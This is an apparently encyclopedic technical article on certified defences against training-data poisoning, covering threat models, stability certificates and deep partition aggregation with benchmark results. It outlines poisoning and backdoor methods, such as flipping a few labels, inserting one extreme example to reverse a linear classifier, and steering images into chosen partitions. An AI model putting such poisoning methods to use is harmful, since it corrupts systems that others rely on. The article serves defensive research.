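# Certified robustness to training-data poisoning through stability and partition aggregation

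## Data poisoning and what a certificate promises

Data poisoning is the insertion, deletion or alteration of training examples to change what a trained model predicts. It is possible whenever outsiders can influence the training data, such as e-mails that users mark as spam, product reviews, or pages collected from the web. Many defences try to detect and remove the poisoned examples. Another line of work, which was extended to individual predictions in 2020, builds learning procedures that come with a proof that the prediction on a given input cannot change as long as the attacker has inserted, deleted or altered no more than a stated number of training examples. This proof is called a certificate, and the largest number it covers is the certified radius. The proofs work by limiting how much any one training example can affect a prediction.

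*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who labels legitimate e-mails as spam and spam as legitimate, so that a filter trained on these labels lets one particular message through. The attacker needs no access to the filter itself, and the tampering can be slight. The researchers also attacked an image classifier that tells dogs from fish, trained on 1,800 labelled pictures from the Dogfish benchmark. For more than 99 percent of the test pictures, they could reverse the classifier's answer by changing at most 23 training labels, using an attack they described as rudimentary.

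### What the attacker may change

The most restricted attacker can only flip labels. Another can only insert examples. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, chose this case because systems constantly take in new reviews and user feedback, whereas an attacker would have to break in to edit stored records. A third attacker can only delete examples. The general attacker can do all of this and also alter existing examples, both input and label, up to some budget. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, formally define each of these attackers. They note that an attacker who replaces b examples has essentially the same power as one who removes b and adds b, except that the size of the dataset stays fixed. Alteration also includes "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned picture still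 appears to a person to have the right label.

Attackers also differ in their goals. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) divides attacks, as is usual, into untargeted attacks, which lower a model's overall performance, targeted attacks, which aim at specific inputs, and backdoor attacks. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the data so that the bank's model approves his loan. This attack is targeted because he cares only about the model's decision on his own application.

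In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to misbehave when its input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger, so the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats poisoning and backdoor attacks separately, and in its overview of existing certificates, the methods based on voting among models cover only changes to the training data. These methods can still be useful against a backdoor if the certificate is computed for the input with the trigger on it. If that certificate holds, the poisoned examples did not cause the prediction, though a model trained on clean data might also be misled by the same pattern. A certificate for the input without the trigger does not apply to the input with it. Most backdoor attacks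 also use more poisoned examples than the certificates cover.

### The definition

Write D for a training set, x for a test input, and g(D, x) for the prediction on x after training on D. The function g contains the whole procedure, training included. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that

g(D, x) = g(D′, x) for every dataset D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ r,

where d counts the changes that lead from one dataset to the other. Some methods prove this outright, others with a confidence level such as 99.9 percent.

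The proof covers every dataset within the certified radius, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data and the algorithm and has unlimited computing power. Each input has its own radius, so the same model can have a radius of 200 for one picture and zero for the next. The radius is also a lower bound on the true robustness, so an input with a certified radius of 10 may withstand 50 changes without anyone being able to prove it. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the exact number of changes an input can withstand is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

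### Two ways of counting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a method that trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and lets them vote, measure distance by the symmetric difference, the number of examples found in exactly one of the two datasets:

d(D, D′) = |D| + |D′| − 2|D ∩ D′|.

Inserting or deleting an example adds one to the distance between D and D′. Altering an example, such as by relabelling a picture, adds two, because the original is missing from D′ and the altered version is missing from D.

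Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study bagging, in which many models train on random subsamples and vote. They use

d(D, D′) = max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|,

which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and alterations that turns D into D′. Here an alteration is a single step and costs one. Starting from 1,000 distinct examples, the two counts come out as follows.

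| Attacker's changes | Symmetric difference | Count used for bagging |
|---|---|---|
| inserts 10 | 10 | 10 |
| deletes 10 | 10 | 10 |
| alters 10 | 20 | 10 |
| inserts 10, deletes 4 | 14 | 10 |

The bagging count is at most the symmetric difference and at least half of it, so the same radius is a stronger claim under the bagging count. A radius of 9 in symmetric difference covers nine insertions but only four alterations, while a radius of 9 in the bagging count covers nine of either. Comparing published radii without converting them can introduce a factor-of-two error.

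Other units are harder to convert. Rosenfeld and colleagues count flipped labels, and their certificate does not cover an attacker who changes anything else. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) adds up the size of the pixel changes over all training images, so a faint change to every image can have the same total as a drastic change to one.

### Why a proof, and why for single predictions

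The case for certificates starts with the failures of defences that lack them. A common defence is sanitisation, which removes outliers before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade sanitisation. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error of a spam filter trained on the Enron e-mail collection from 3 to 24 percent. Testing a defence against known attacks does not protect it against new ones, and Jia and colleagues describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game.

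Steinhardt and colleagues had already tried to avoid this problem by bounding the damage from all attacks at once. In their setting, the attacker adds εn examples to n clean ones. The defender discards every point too far from the centre of its class and fits a linear classifier to the rest. They then bound the average test loss in three steps.

1. With enough data, the loss on test data is close to the loss on the clean training data.
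2. A loss is never negative, so the clean training loss is at most the total loss on the clean points and the surviving poisoned points together.
3. The defender's model minimises that total. Its value is therefore no larger than what any other model θ would give, which is at most the clean loss of θ plus ε times the worst loss that a single point can inflict on θ after passing the filter.

An algorithm searches for a θ that makes the last sum small. The worst points it finds along the way form a real attack, which shows how loose the bound is. The argument requires a convex loss and relies on two approximations, the one in step 1 and the assumption that the filter does little harm to the clean data.

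With poisoned data equal to 30 percent of the clean set, the certified test error was at most 10 percent on Dogfish and 7 percent on pictures of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and no attack tried raised the error above 4 percent. Those figures assume a defender who knows the true class centres. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the attack shifted the estimates and raised the error on the digits to 40 percent. Text was more vulnerable even when the defender knew the true centres, with 3 percent of poisoned data raising the error on IMDB reviews from 12 to 23 percent.

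Even where such a bound is tight, it covers only the average error. A bank's model can keep its error rate below 7 percent and still misjudge a particular loan applicant, who has an incentive to cause that error. Rosenfeld and colleagues make this point about loans and parole, and their certificate against label flips was the first to apply to individual predictions. The literature calls such certificates pointwise and the older guarantees distributional. Pointwise certificates also don't assume that training and test data come from the same source, because each certificate concerns one specific input.

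### Reading a certified-accuracy curve

Researchers summarise pointwise certificates by the certified accuracy at r, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a model classifies eight of ten test pictures correctly, and the radii of these eight are 0, 2, 2, 5, 9, 9, 14 and 30. Certified accuracy is 80 percent at r = 0, 50 percent at r = 5, 40 percent at r = 6 and 20 percent at r = 10. It never rises as r grows. Many papers report the median certified radius, which is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is still at least 50 percent, here 5.

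On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the certified accuracy of Rosenfeld and colleagues' method falls to 50 percent at 175 label flips. It stays above 10 percent, the accuracy of blind guessing, up to 427 flips, which is less than one percent of the labels. A model that always answers "cat" is also right on a tenth of the pictures, and no poisoning can change its answers, so its certified accuracy is 10 percent at every radius. A certified accuracy below 10 percent is therefore of little use, however large the radius.

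Each point on the curve is a guaranteed minimum. If the curve shows 50 percent at 175 flips, no choice of 175 flips can bring accuracy on the test set below 50 percent, though there may be no attack that brings it down that far. Papers sometimes plot an undefended model on the same axes. That curve is an upper bound because it shows accuracy under attacks that were actually run, so the model's true robustness can be lower than the curve but not higher.

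Real attacks should also do less damage than the curve allows because one training run has only one poisoned dataset. Levine and Feizi state that the attacker may use the budget separately for each test input, with a different set of poisoned examples every time. Suppose half of the test predictions can be changed only by altering one group of training examples, the other half only by altering a second group, and the budget covers only one group. Certified accuracy is then zero, since each input is vulnerable on its own, yet any single attack leaves half of the predictions unchanged. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes the maximum number of predictions that one attack can change at once, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also defines a certified accuracy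 for one shared set of poisons. The separate budget is the right model for the loan applicant, who cares about only one input, but it is too pessimistic for an attacker who wants to ruin a service.

### Unchanged is not the same as correct

A certificate guarantees that poisoning within the budget did not change the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) notes that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". Certified accuracy also measures correctness, but only because the benchmark supplies true labels, which are not available for new inputs in use.

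In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) regard it as a serious weakness that a certificate can guarantee an unchanged prediction without guaranteeing a correct one. For example, a learner that ignores its data and always answers "negative" can be certified for any poisoning budget. They instead want a learner to give each prediction with a level η, such that the prediction is correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training data. This guarantee requires assuming that the true labelling rule belongs to a class of rules known in advance. Certificates for unchanged predictions don't need that assumption, so they can cover neural networks trained on photographs, where it would be hard to justify.

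### Which dataset the certificate is about

In experiments, D is a benchmark that everyone assumes is clean, and the radius counts changes to it. In deployment, D is the dataset the defender holds after any attack. The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues does not help there because computing it requires the clean data, and they offer it as a tool for the design stage. A pointwise certificate still applies. Let D_obs be the dataset the defender holds and D_clean the one that would have existed without the attack.

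1. The defender trains on D_obs and proves that g(D_obs, x) = g(D′, x) for every D′ with d(D_obs, D′) ≤ r.
2. If the attacker made at most r changes, then d(D_clean, D_obs) ≤ r, and by symmetry d(D_obs, D_clean) ≤ r.
3. So D_clean is one of the datasets D′, and g(D_obs, x) = g(D_clean, x).

The defender thus learns what a model trained on the clean data would have predicted, without seeing that data. This conclusion depends on an assumed limit on the number of changes the attacker made, and the proof provides no way to check that assumption.

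The second line depends on symmetry, which both of the counts above have. A threat model that allows only insertions is not symmetric. If the attacker inserted examples, getting from D_obs back to D_clean requires deletions, so the defender needs a certificate against deletions. Jia and colleagues obtain different certified radii for insertions and deletions.

The attacker can still reduce the number of predictions the defender can certify, although he cannot make a certificate false. Suppose the prediction at x truly withstands R changes to the clean data, and the attacker makes s of them. Any dataset within R − s changes of D_obs is within R changes of D_clean, so the prediction withstands at least R − s further changes, and possibly no more. To vouch for the prediction, the defender needs a radius of at least s on the observed data, which is guaranteed only if the true radius on the clean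 data is at least 2s. Certified accuracy at r = 100 on a clean benchmark measures the share of predictions that are correct and that 100 poisoned examples cannot overturn. The share that a defender could still certify after such an attack may therefore be smaller.

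## From algorithmic stability to predictions that cannot change

The idea of limiting the influence of a single training example is older than the work on poisoning. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) wanted to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, so they measured how much the model changes when one training example is removed. They were concerned with random sampling rather than attackers, but their strictest definition, uniform stability, bounds the change for every training set, removed example and test input, so it still holds when an attacker chooses them.

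Suppose a learner outputs a real-valued score f(D, x), and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The learner is uniformly stable with constant β if

|f(D, x) − f(D′, x)| ≤ β

for every input x and all datasets D and D′ that differ by one inserted or deleted example. Bousquet and Elisseeff state uniform stability for the loss and call this version, for scores, classification stability. An alteration is a deletion followed by an insertion, so it moves the score by up to 2β. Some authors define β by replacement instead, among them Huang and Vishnoi (2019), in *Stable and Fair Classification*, and then one alteration costs a single β. The definition by insertion and deletion fits the symmetric difference.

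The argument works only if the learner outputs a score, because a label cannot change by a small amount. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the learner outputs only labels and each error counts as 1, β is either 0 or 1, and β = 0 means that the learner returns the same function whatever data it is trained on.

### The score-margin certificate

A certificate follows from uniform stability in three steps.

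1. If D′ lies at symmetric difference r from D, a chain of r single insertions and deletions leads from D to D′.
2. Each link of the chain moves the score at x by at most β, so the whole chain moves it by at most rβ.
3. If |f(D, x)| > rβ, the score cannot reach zero, and its sign is the same for D and D′.

The certified radius is therefore the largest whole number below |f(D, x)|/β. The second step passes through datasets that nobody has trained on, so β must hold for all datasets, not only for D. Huang and Vishnoi prove the same statement for one replaced example in work on making fair classifiers less sensitive to the choice of training data.

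### A regularised linear classifier

For some learners β has a simple formula. Take a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x, trained by minimising

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the average hinge loss. An example's hinge loss is zero when the classifier labels it correctly with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. The second term, the regulariser, penalises large weights. Assume that every training and test input has length at most κ. Let w be the solution when the data include the example (x₁, y₁), and w′ the solution without it. Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof, in short form, is as follows.

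1. Multiply the objective by n, so that the penalty becomes λn‖w‖². Because of this penalty, moving from the minimiser w to w′ raises the first objective by at least λn‖w − w′‖². Moving from w′ to w raises the second objective by at least as much.
2. Add the two inequalities. The losses on all shared examples cancel, and what remains is that 2λn‖w − w′‖² is at most the difference between the losses of w′ and w on the one example (x₁, y₁).
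3. The hinge loss never changes faster than the score, so that difference is at most |(w − w′)·x₁|, which is at most κ‖w − w′‖. Hence ‖w − w′‖ ≤ κ/(2λn).
4. The score at a test input x changes by at most ‖w − w′‖ times the length of x, which gives

β = κ²/(2λn).

The same constant applies to kernel classifiers, which replace the dot product with a similarity function K(x, x′), if √K(x, x) replaces the length of x. The result covers classifiers without an intercept, a term independent of x that is often added to the score. Bousquet and Elisseeff leave open whether it extends to classifiers with one.

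With 50,000 training examples and κ = 1, an input whose score is 1 gets the following radii.

| λ | β | Insertions or deletions covered | Alterations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 4,999 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 999 | 499 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 99 | 49 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9 | 4 |

The constant depends on how the penalty is scaled and whether an example is removed or replaced, so it is easy to be off by a factor of two. Binghamton University's *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability*, a set of course notes, uses the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and obtains κ²/(λn) for removing an example. Huang and Vishnoi keep λ‖w‖² and obtain the same formula for the hinge loss, but for replacing an example. The proof also uses the same λn in both objectives, so a defender has to fix this product in advance. Otherwise, every insertion would slightly change the penalty as well.

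The table seems to recommend a very large λ, but a stronger penalty also shrinks the scores. Once λ exceeds κ²/2, no score reaches 1 any more, every training example lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss, and the solution is simply

f(x) = (1/(2λn)) Σ yᵢ xᵢ·x.

The score and β now both fall as 1/λ, so the radius stops growing. The classifier has become a vote in which each training example supports its own label with a weight that depends on its similarity to x. This classifier is very stable but can fit only simple patterns.

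The stability comes from the penalty, not from the linear form. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* assumes no particular training procedure and studies how many labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. For one handwritten 0, changing two of the thousands of training labels was enough for such a classifier to label it a 4.

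### Why inserted points need a bounded norm

The factor κ² in the constant is the length of the test input times the length of the inserted or deleted example. The defender can measure the first length, but the attacker controls the second, and without a limit on it a single example can change any prediction.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers. Of 50,000 clean examples, some lie at +1 with a positive label and the rest at −1 with a negative label. With λ = 0.01, the trained weight is 1 and all predictions are correct. The attacker then inserts one example at −100,000 with a positive label. A small increase in the weight now lowers the total loss on the clean examples by 50,000 times the increase, but raises the loss on the inserted example by twice as much. The minimum therefore moves to a weight of −1/100,000, and every prediction reverses.

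The defender can fix this by shortening every input longer than κ to length κ before training. The rule must treat each example separately, because dividing all inputs by the largest length in the dataset would let one extreme inserted example shrink all the others. The problem doesn't arise with the widely used Gaussian kernel, because K(x, x) = 1 for every x.

No comparable formula exists for neural networks in general. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) write that computing uniform stability exactly is usually intractable for deep networks. They instead compute a bound specific to the given dataset by enclosing all the weights that training could reach after a given number of training examples are replaced. The enclosure is valid but loosens as networks get deeper or train for longer. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*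 (2022) also works from the given dataset. It determines whether biased training data could change a single linear regression prediction, without modifying the training procedure.

### Voting over disjoint partitions

Voting makes β small without any analysis of the training algorithm. Levine and Feizi's method splits the training set into k disjoint partitions and trains one base classifier on each. If an example's partition depends only on the example itself, inserting or deleting one example does not move the others, so it affects only one base classifier and changes at most one vote. If we define a class's score as its share of the k votes, each score changes by at most 1/k, so β = 1/k.

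The base classifier can be a deep network or a program that memorises its data. An example at −100,000 may ruin the classifier trained on its partition, but it can change only one vote, so the inputs need no length limit.

With k base classifiers, inserting or deleting r training examples can lower the winner's vote share and raise any rival's by at most r/k each. The label therefore cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2r votes. If 1,000 base classifiers vote 620 to 380, the lead of 240 votes guarantees the label against up to 119 insertions or deletions, or 59 alterations, since an altered example can leave one partition and enter another. Levine and Feizi's full theorem also handles ties.

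The number of partitions, k, plays much the same role as λ in the linear classifier. A larger k makes β smaller, but each base classifier then learns from fewer examples (only about 50 when 50,000 examples are split into 1,000 partitions), so the votes become less accurate and less unanimous. Differential privacy is another kind of worst-case stability, which applies to the probability of an output instead of the vote share.

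### Why stability on average is not enough

Uniform stability is a demanding condition, and much of learning theory relies on weaker ones. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define hypothesis stability, which bounds the expected change in the loss when both the training set and the test input are random. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is very stable in this sense, because removing a given training example changes the predicted label of a random test input with probability at most 1/n. Its uniform stability is still trivial, because an attacker who knows the test input can change the prediction by inserting a single mislabelled example right beside it.

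Experiments with random training sets have the same limitation. Huang and Vishnoi trained classifiers on pairs of random training sets from the Adult benchmark and counted the test predictions on which the two classifiers disagreed. For one algorithm, adding a penalty with λ = 0.02 reduced the average count from 70 to 25. The reduction is useful evidence about chance variation, but a random draw rarely contains the one example that would do the most damage to the prediction at a particular input.

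Bagging shows how far apart the average and the worst case can be. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, replace the vote with an average of the models' outputs. Let p = m/n be the chance that a given example is in a random subsample of size m. They prove that for any base learner with outputs between 0 and 1, any dataset and any test input, at most a share q of the training examples can each move the average by more than t when removed, provided that

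q t² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

This holds in the limit of infinitely many subsamples, and using a finite number adds sampling error. The theorem requires only bounded outputs from the base learner, and it allows the training data and the test input to come from different sources. Soloff and colleagues show that it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

With n = 50,000, subsamples of half the data and t = 0.1, the share q is 0.0005, so at most 25 of the 50,000 examples can each move the output by more than 0.1. A randomly removed example will almost never be one of them, but an attacker will look for them. An example the attacker inserts can also be one of the 25, since the theorem does not limit which examples they are.

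The theorem also does not limit how far those few examples can move the output, but Soloff and colleagues bound this separately. The bagged output is a weighted average of the models trained on the example, with total weight p, and the models trained without it, with total weight 1 − p. Removing the example leaves only the second group. The averages of the two groups differ by at most 1, so the output moves by at most p. No smaller bound holds for all base learners. Soloff and colleagues show this with a base learner that outputs 1 if the test input occurs in its training data and 0 otherwise. If the input occurs exactly once in the full training set, the bagged output is p, and deleting that example reduces it to 0.

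For subsamples of half the data, the worst-case β is therefore 0.5. An output between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5 away from the decision threshold of 0.5, so this β cannot certify even one deletion. Subsamples of 50 examples out of 50,000 reduce β to 0.001, the same value as for a vote over 1,000 partitions of 50 examples each. A useful worst-case guarantee for arbitrary base learners thus requires training each one on a small part of the data, whereas the average-case guarantee allows training each on half of it or more.

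*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) extends ordinary stability to cover an attacker. In ordinary stability, a fresh random example replaces the one at a fixed position. In the paper's version, called prediction stability, the attacker chooses which examples to replace after seeing the test input, and may replace many. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) expresses this as a formula that finds the worst dataset within the attacker's budget for each training set and test input, then takes the average. If the average over training sets came first, the attacker would have to choose the replacements without knowing the data. A certificate omits the average altogether, because it applies to a particular training set and test input.

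### Generalisation bounds and certificates

A generalisation bound needs the expected change to be small. A certificate can accept a large change in the score, but the label at one input must not change at all. The same β can therefore be useless for one purpose and good for the other. For the classifier in the table, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate on new data is at most a clipped version of the training loss plus

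κ²/(λn) + (1 + 2κ²/λ) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 50,000, κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 1.1, so the bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet the same β of 0.001 certifies an input with a score of 1 against 999 insertions. By contrast, the nearest-neighbour classifier's average stability supports generalisation bounds, but one inserted example can change its prediction.

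A certificate for one dataset also does not bound the expected gap between training and test error, because that expectation includes datasets that were not drawn. To derive such a bound from certificates, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker need an additional inequality that limits how quickly stability can worsen from one dataset to its neighbours. A generalisation bound, in turn, does not certify individual predictions. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) proves that a generalisation bound based on uniform stability has the same value whether or not an attacker has altered the training data. The bound holds for the poisoned model even if poisoning has changed its prediction on the attacker's target input.

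## Deep partition aggregation: disjoint data, separate models, majority vote

A vote over k disjoint partitions has a stability constant of 1/k, regardless of which algorithm trains the base classifiers. Levine and Feizi used this fact to build a defence called deep partition aggregation (DPA). To their knowledge, DPA gave the first certificates for individual predictions against an attacker who can insert and delete whole training examples.

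### The algorithm

DPA needs a learning algorithm for the base classifiers, a number of partitions k, and a hash function h that maps any labelled example to an integer. DPA works as follows.

1. An example z goes into partition h(z) mod k, the remainder after dividing h(z) by k.
2. The defender trains one base classifier on each partition.
3. For a test input x, each base classifier votes for one class. The prediction is the class with the most votes, even if it has fewer than half of them. If several classes tie, the one with the smallest index number wins.

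For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of all pixel values as h. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit, this sum can reach 199,920, far more than the number of partitions. The remainders therefore spread fairly evenly, and the partitions have roughly equal sizes, which helps accuracy but is not required for the proof.

### Why the hash may depend on only one example

The hash function can be any fixed rule, but its value must depend only on the example itself. Suppose the defender instead assigns examples in file order, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2 and so on. An attacker who inserts one example at the top of the file moves every other example to the next partition. This changes all k partitions, so all k votes may change.

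Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this condition in a general form in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. They divide the data into objects that an attacker may have poisoned and objects known to be clean. An object's partition may depend on its own value and on the clean objects, but not on any other object that may be poisoned. The objects need not be independent random draws, so the method also works for graphs, where the attacker may add or remove links between nodes. Gosch and colleagues assign each link to a partition by hashing the features of the two nodes it connects.

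Anyone can compute the sum of an image's pixel values and change it. Brightening one pixel by three steps moves the image three partitions along. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, report that this has led some researchers to wrongly assume that attackers can easily choose which base classifier to poison. The certificate is valid either way, because its proof already assumes the worst placement, with every poisoned example in a different partition. An attacker who steers 100 examples into one partition changes at most one vote. Controlling placement can only help an attacker whose budget exceeds the certified radius, for example if changing one base classifier takes several poisoned examples.

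To make it harder for an attacker to steer images into chosen partitions, Wang and Feizi multiply each pixel value by a random weight and add up the products modulo a large prime. With two such sums per image, the probability that any two of 1.28 million images share a hash value is about 10⁻¹⁷.

### Making training deterministic

The proof also requires that a partition the attacker has not touched produces exactly the same base classifier as before. Neural network training normally fails this requirement because it starts from random weights and depends on the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different votes. Votes could then change even in partitions without poison, and the number of poisoned examples would no longer limit the number of changed votes.

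Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each partition by their pixel values and label, and set the random seed before training. The base classifier then depends only on which examples its partition contains, not on their original order.

Training on each partition uses the partition's number as the random seed. A common seed would be just as valid, but separate seeds made the vote more accurate in all seven DPA experiments that compared the two, by up to 0.9 percentage points. The seed controls how images are cropped during training, and Levine and Feizi suggest that identical crops may bias all the base classifiers in the same way.

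Preprocessing can also invalidate the proof. The existing implementation of the network that Levine and Feizi adopted rescales images with constants derived from the entire training set, even when it trains on a small part of it. Through these constants, one inserted image could slightly change all k base classifiers, so Levine and Feizi compute them separately for each partition.

According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), the documentation for the library that Levine and Feizi used, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs. The certificate therefore compares the defender's prediction with the one that the same software on the same hardware would have produced from different training data.

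### The certified radius

Let c be the predicted class at input x and n(c) the number of votes it receives. For a rival class c′, let τ(c′) be 1 if the rival would win a tie against c, because it has the smaller index, and 0 otherwise. The certified radius is

r = ⌊ ( n(c) − max [ n(c′) + τ(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋,

where the maximum is over all rivals and the outer brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi prove that the prediction is the same for every dataset D′ within symmetric difference r of D.

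1. D′ and D differ by at most r inserted or deleted examples. Each of these belongs to one partition, so at most r partitions differ.
2. An unchanged partition yields the same base classifier and therefore the same vote. At most r votes change.
3. The predicted class keeps at least n(c) − r votes, and a rival has at most n(c′) + r.
4. Class c still wins if n(c) − r ≥ n(c′) + r + τ(c′) for every rival. Rearranged, this is 2r ≤ n(c) − [n(c′) + τ(c′)], and the formula gives the largest whole number r that satisfies it for all rivals.

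For example, suppose 900 of 1,200 base classifiers vote for one class, 200 vote for a rival that wins ties, and the other 100 vote for other classes. The radius is (900 − 201)/2 = 349.5, rounded down to 349. If 349 base classifiers switch from the winner to the rival, the winner still leads by 551 votes to 549. One more switch ties the vote at 550, and the rival wins. Against a rival that loses ties, the radius would be 350. A radius of 349 covers 349 insertions or deletions, or 174 alterations.

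This certificate holds with certainty, not just with high probability, and the defender needs only the vote counts to compute it. It is also pessimistic, which Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, attribute to the assumption that a single poisoned label can change a base classifier's vote. In practice, base classifiers often withstand more poisoning, as Wang and Feizi found in backdoor tests on ImageNet photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* obtains better certificates by using each example to train several base classifiers.

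### Results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and GTSRB (39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). All base classifiers were convolutional networks. In the table below, base accuracy is the average accuracy of the individual base classifiers, and clean accuracy is the accuracy of the vote without any attack. Radii are measured in symmetric difference.

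| Dataset | k | Examples per partition | Base accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling k/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 500 |
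| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 50 |

On MNIST, the median radius of 509 is 0.85 percent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the best median is 9 examples out of 50,000, or about 0.02 percent, and with that setting the vote misclassifies three images in ten. With 1,000 partitions, CIFAR-10 has no median radius because fewer than half of the predictions are correct before any attack.

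The traffic-sign result is stronger than it looks from the raw number, because a traffic-sign class has about 900 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Twenty insertions are about 2 percent of a traffic-sign class, while nine insertions are about 0.2 percent of a CIFAR-10 class.

### More votes or better votes

A vote gap cannot exceed k, so no radius can exceed k/2. More partitions raise this ceiling, but they also leave each model with less training data, which lowers its accuracy. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions raises the ceiling by a factor of 2.5 but the median radius by only 14 percent, because base accuracy drops from 77 to 50 percent. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions reduces the median radius from 9 to 5. The larger ensemble can still certify a few images at radii that are impossible with 50 partitions, so the best k depends on whether the defender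 wants moderate protection for most inputs or strong protection for some.

The number of examples each model needs depends on the task. Splitting MNIST into 1,200 partitions or CIFAR-10 into 1,000 leaves 50 examples per partition, about five per class. Base accuracy is then 77 percent on MNIST but only 23 percent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10 percent.

The vote can be much more accurate than the base classifiers if their mistakes are spread over many classes. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, a base classifier is right about half the time, while the vote is right on 93 percent of the digits. On average, the correct digit gets about 1,486 votes. If the remaining votes were spread evenly over the other nine digits, each would get about 168, and the radius would be about 660. The actual median radius is 509, presumably because many wrong votes go to the digit that looks most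 like the correct one.

DPA's trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness improves when its base classifiers can learn from fewer examples. The traffic-sign photographs vary widely in lighting, and a small partition may contain no dark pictures of a particular sign. When Levine and Feizi evened out the images' brightness before training, base accuracy with 50 partitions rose from 74 to 81 percent and the median certified radius from 20 to 23. The benefit was much larger with 100 partitions, where such gaps are more common. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), DPA with the most data-efficient base learner is optimal up to a constant factor if the conjecture in the title is true.

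Some datasets are too small to partition. Gosch and colleagues tried plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a graph of scientific papers in seven classes. With 281 partitions, the vote could certify robustness to at most 140 label flips, yet each base classifier had only four labelled papers on average, fewer than the number of classes. With 80 partitions, accuracy was close to 40 percent, compared with about 79 percent for a single model trained on everything. Partitioning the links worked no better. Beyond 50 partitions, the papers in each one had almost no links left, so the models could do little more than a model that ignores links, which is immune to link changes anyway.

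Using many partitions also takes more computing time. On one graphics processor, training takes about 75 minutes in total for the 50 CIFAR-10 base classifiers and more than 13 hours for the 3,000 MNIST ones, although they can train in parallel. Every prediction requires running all k networks. Wang and Feizi reduce this computation by making each network narrower by a factor of √k. The computation in most layers grows with the square of their width, so k narrow networks together need about as much as one full-width network.

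### A variant for label flips

SS-DPA, Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version of DPA, applies when the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so each base classifier receives all of them but only the labels from its own partition.

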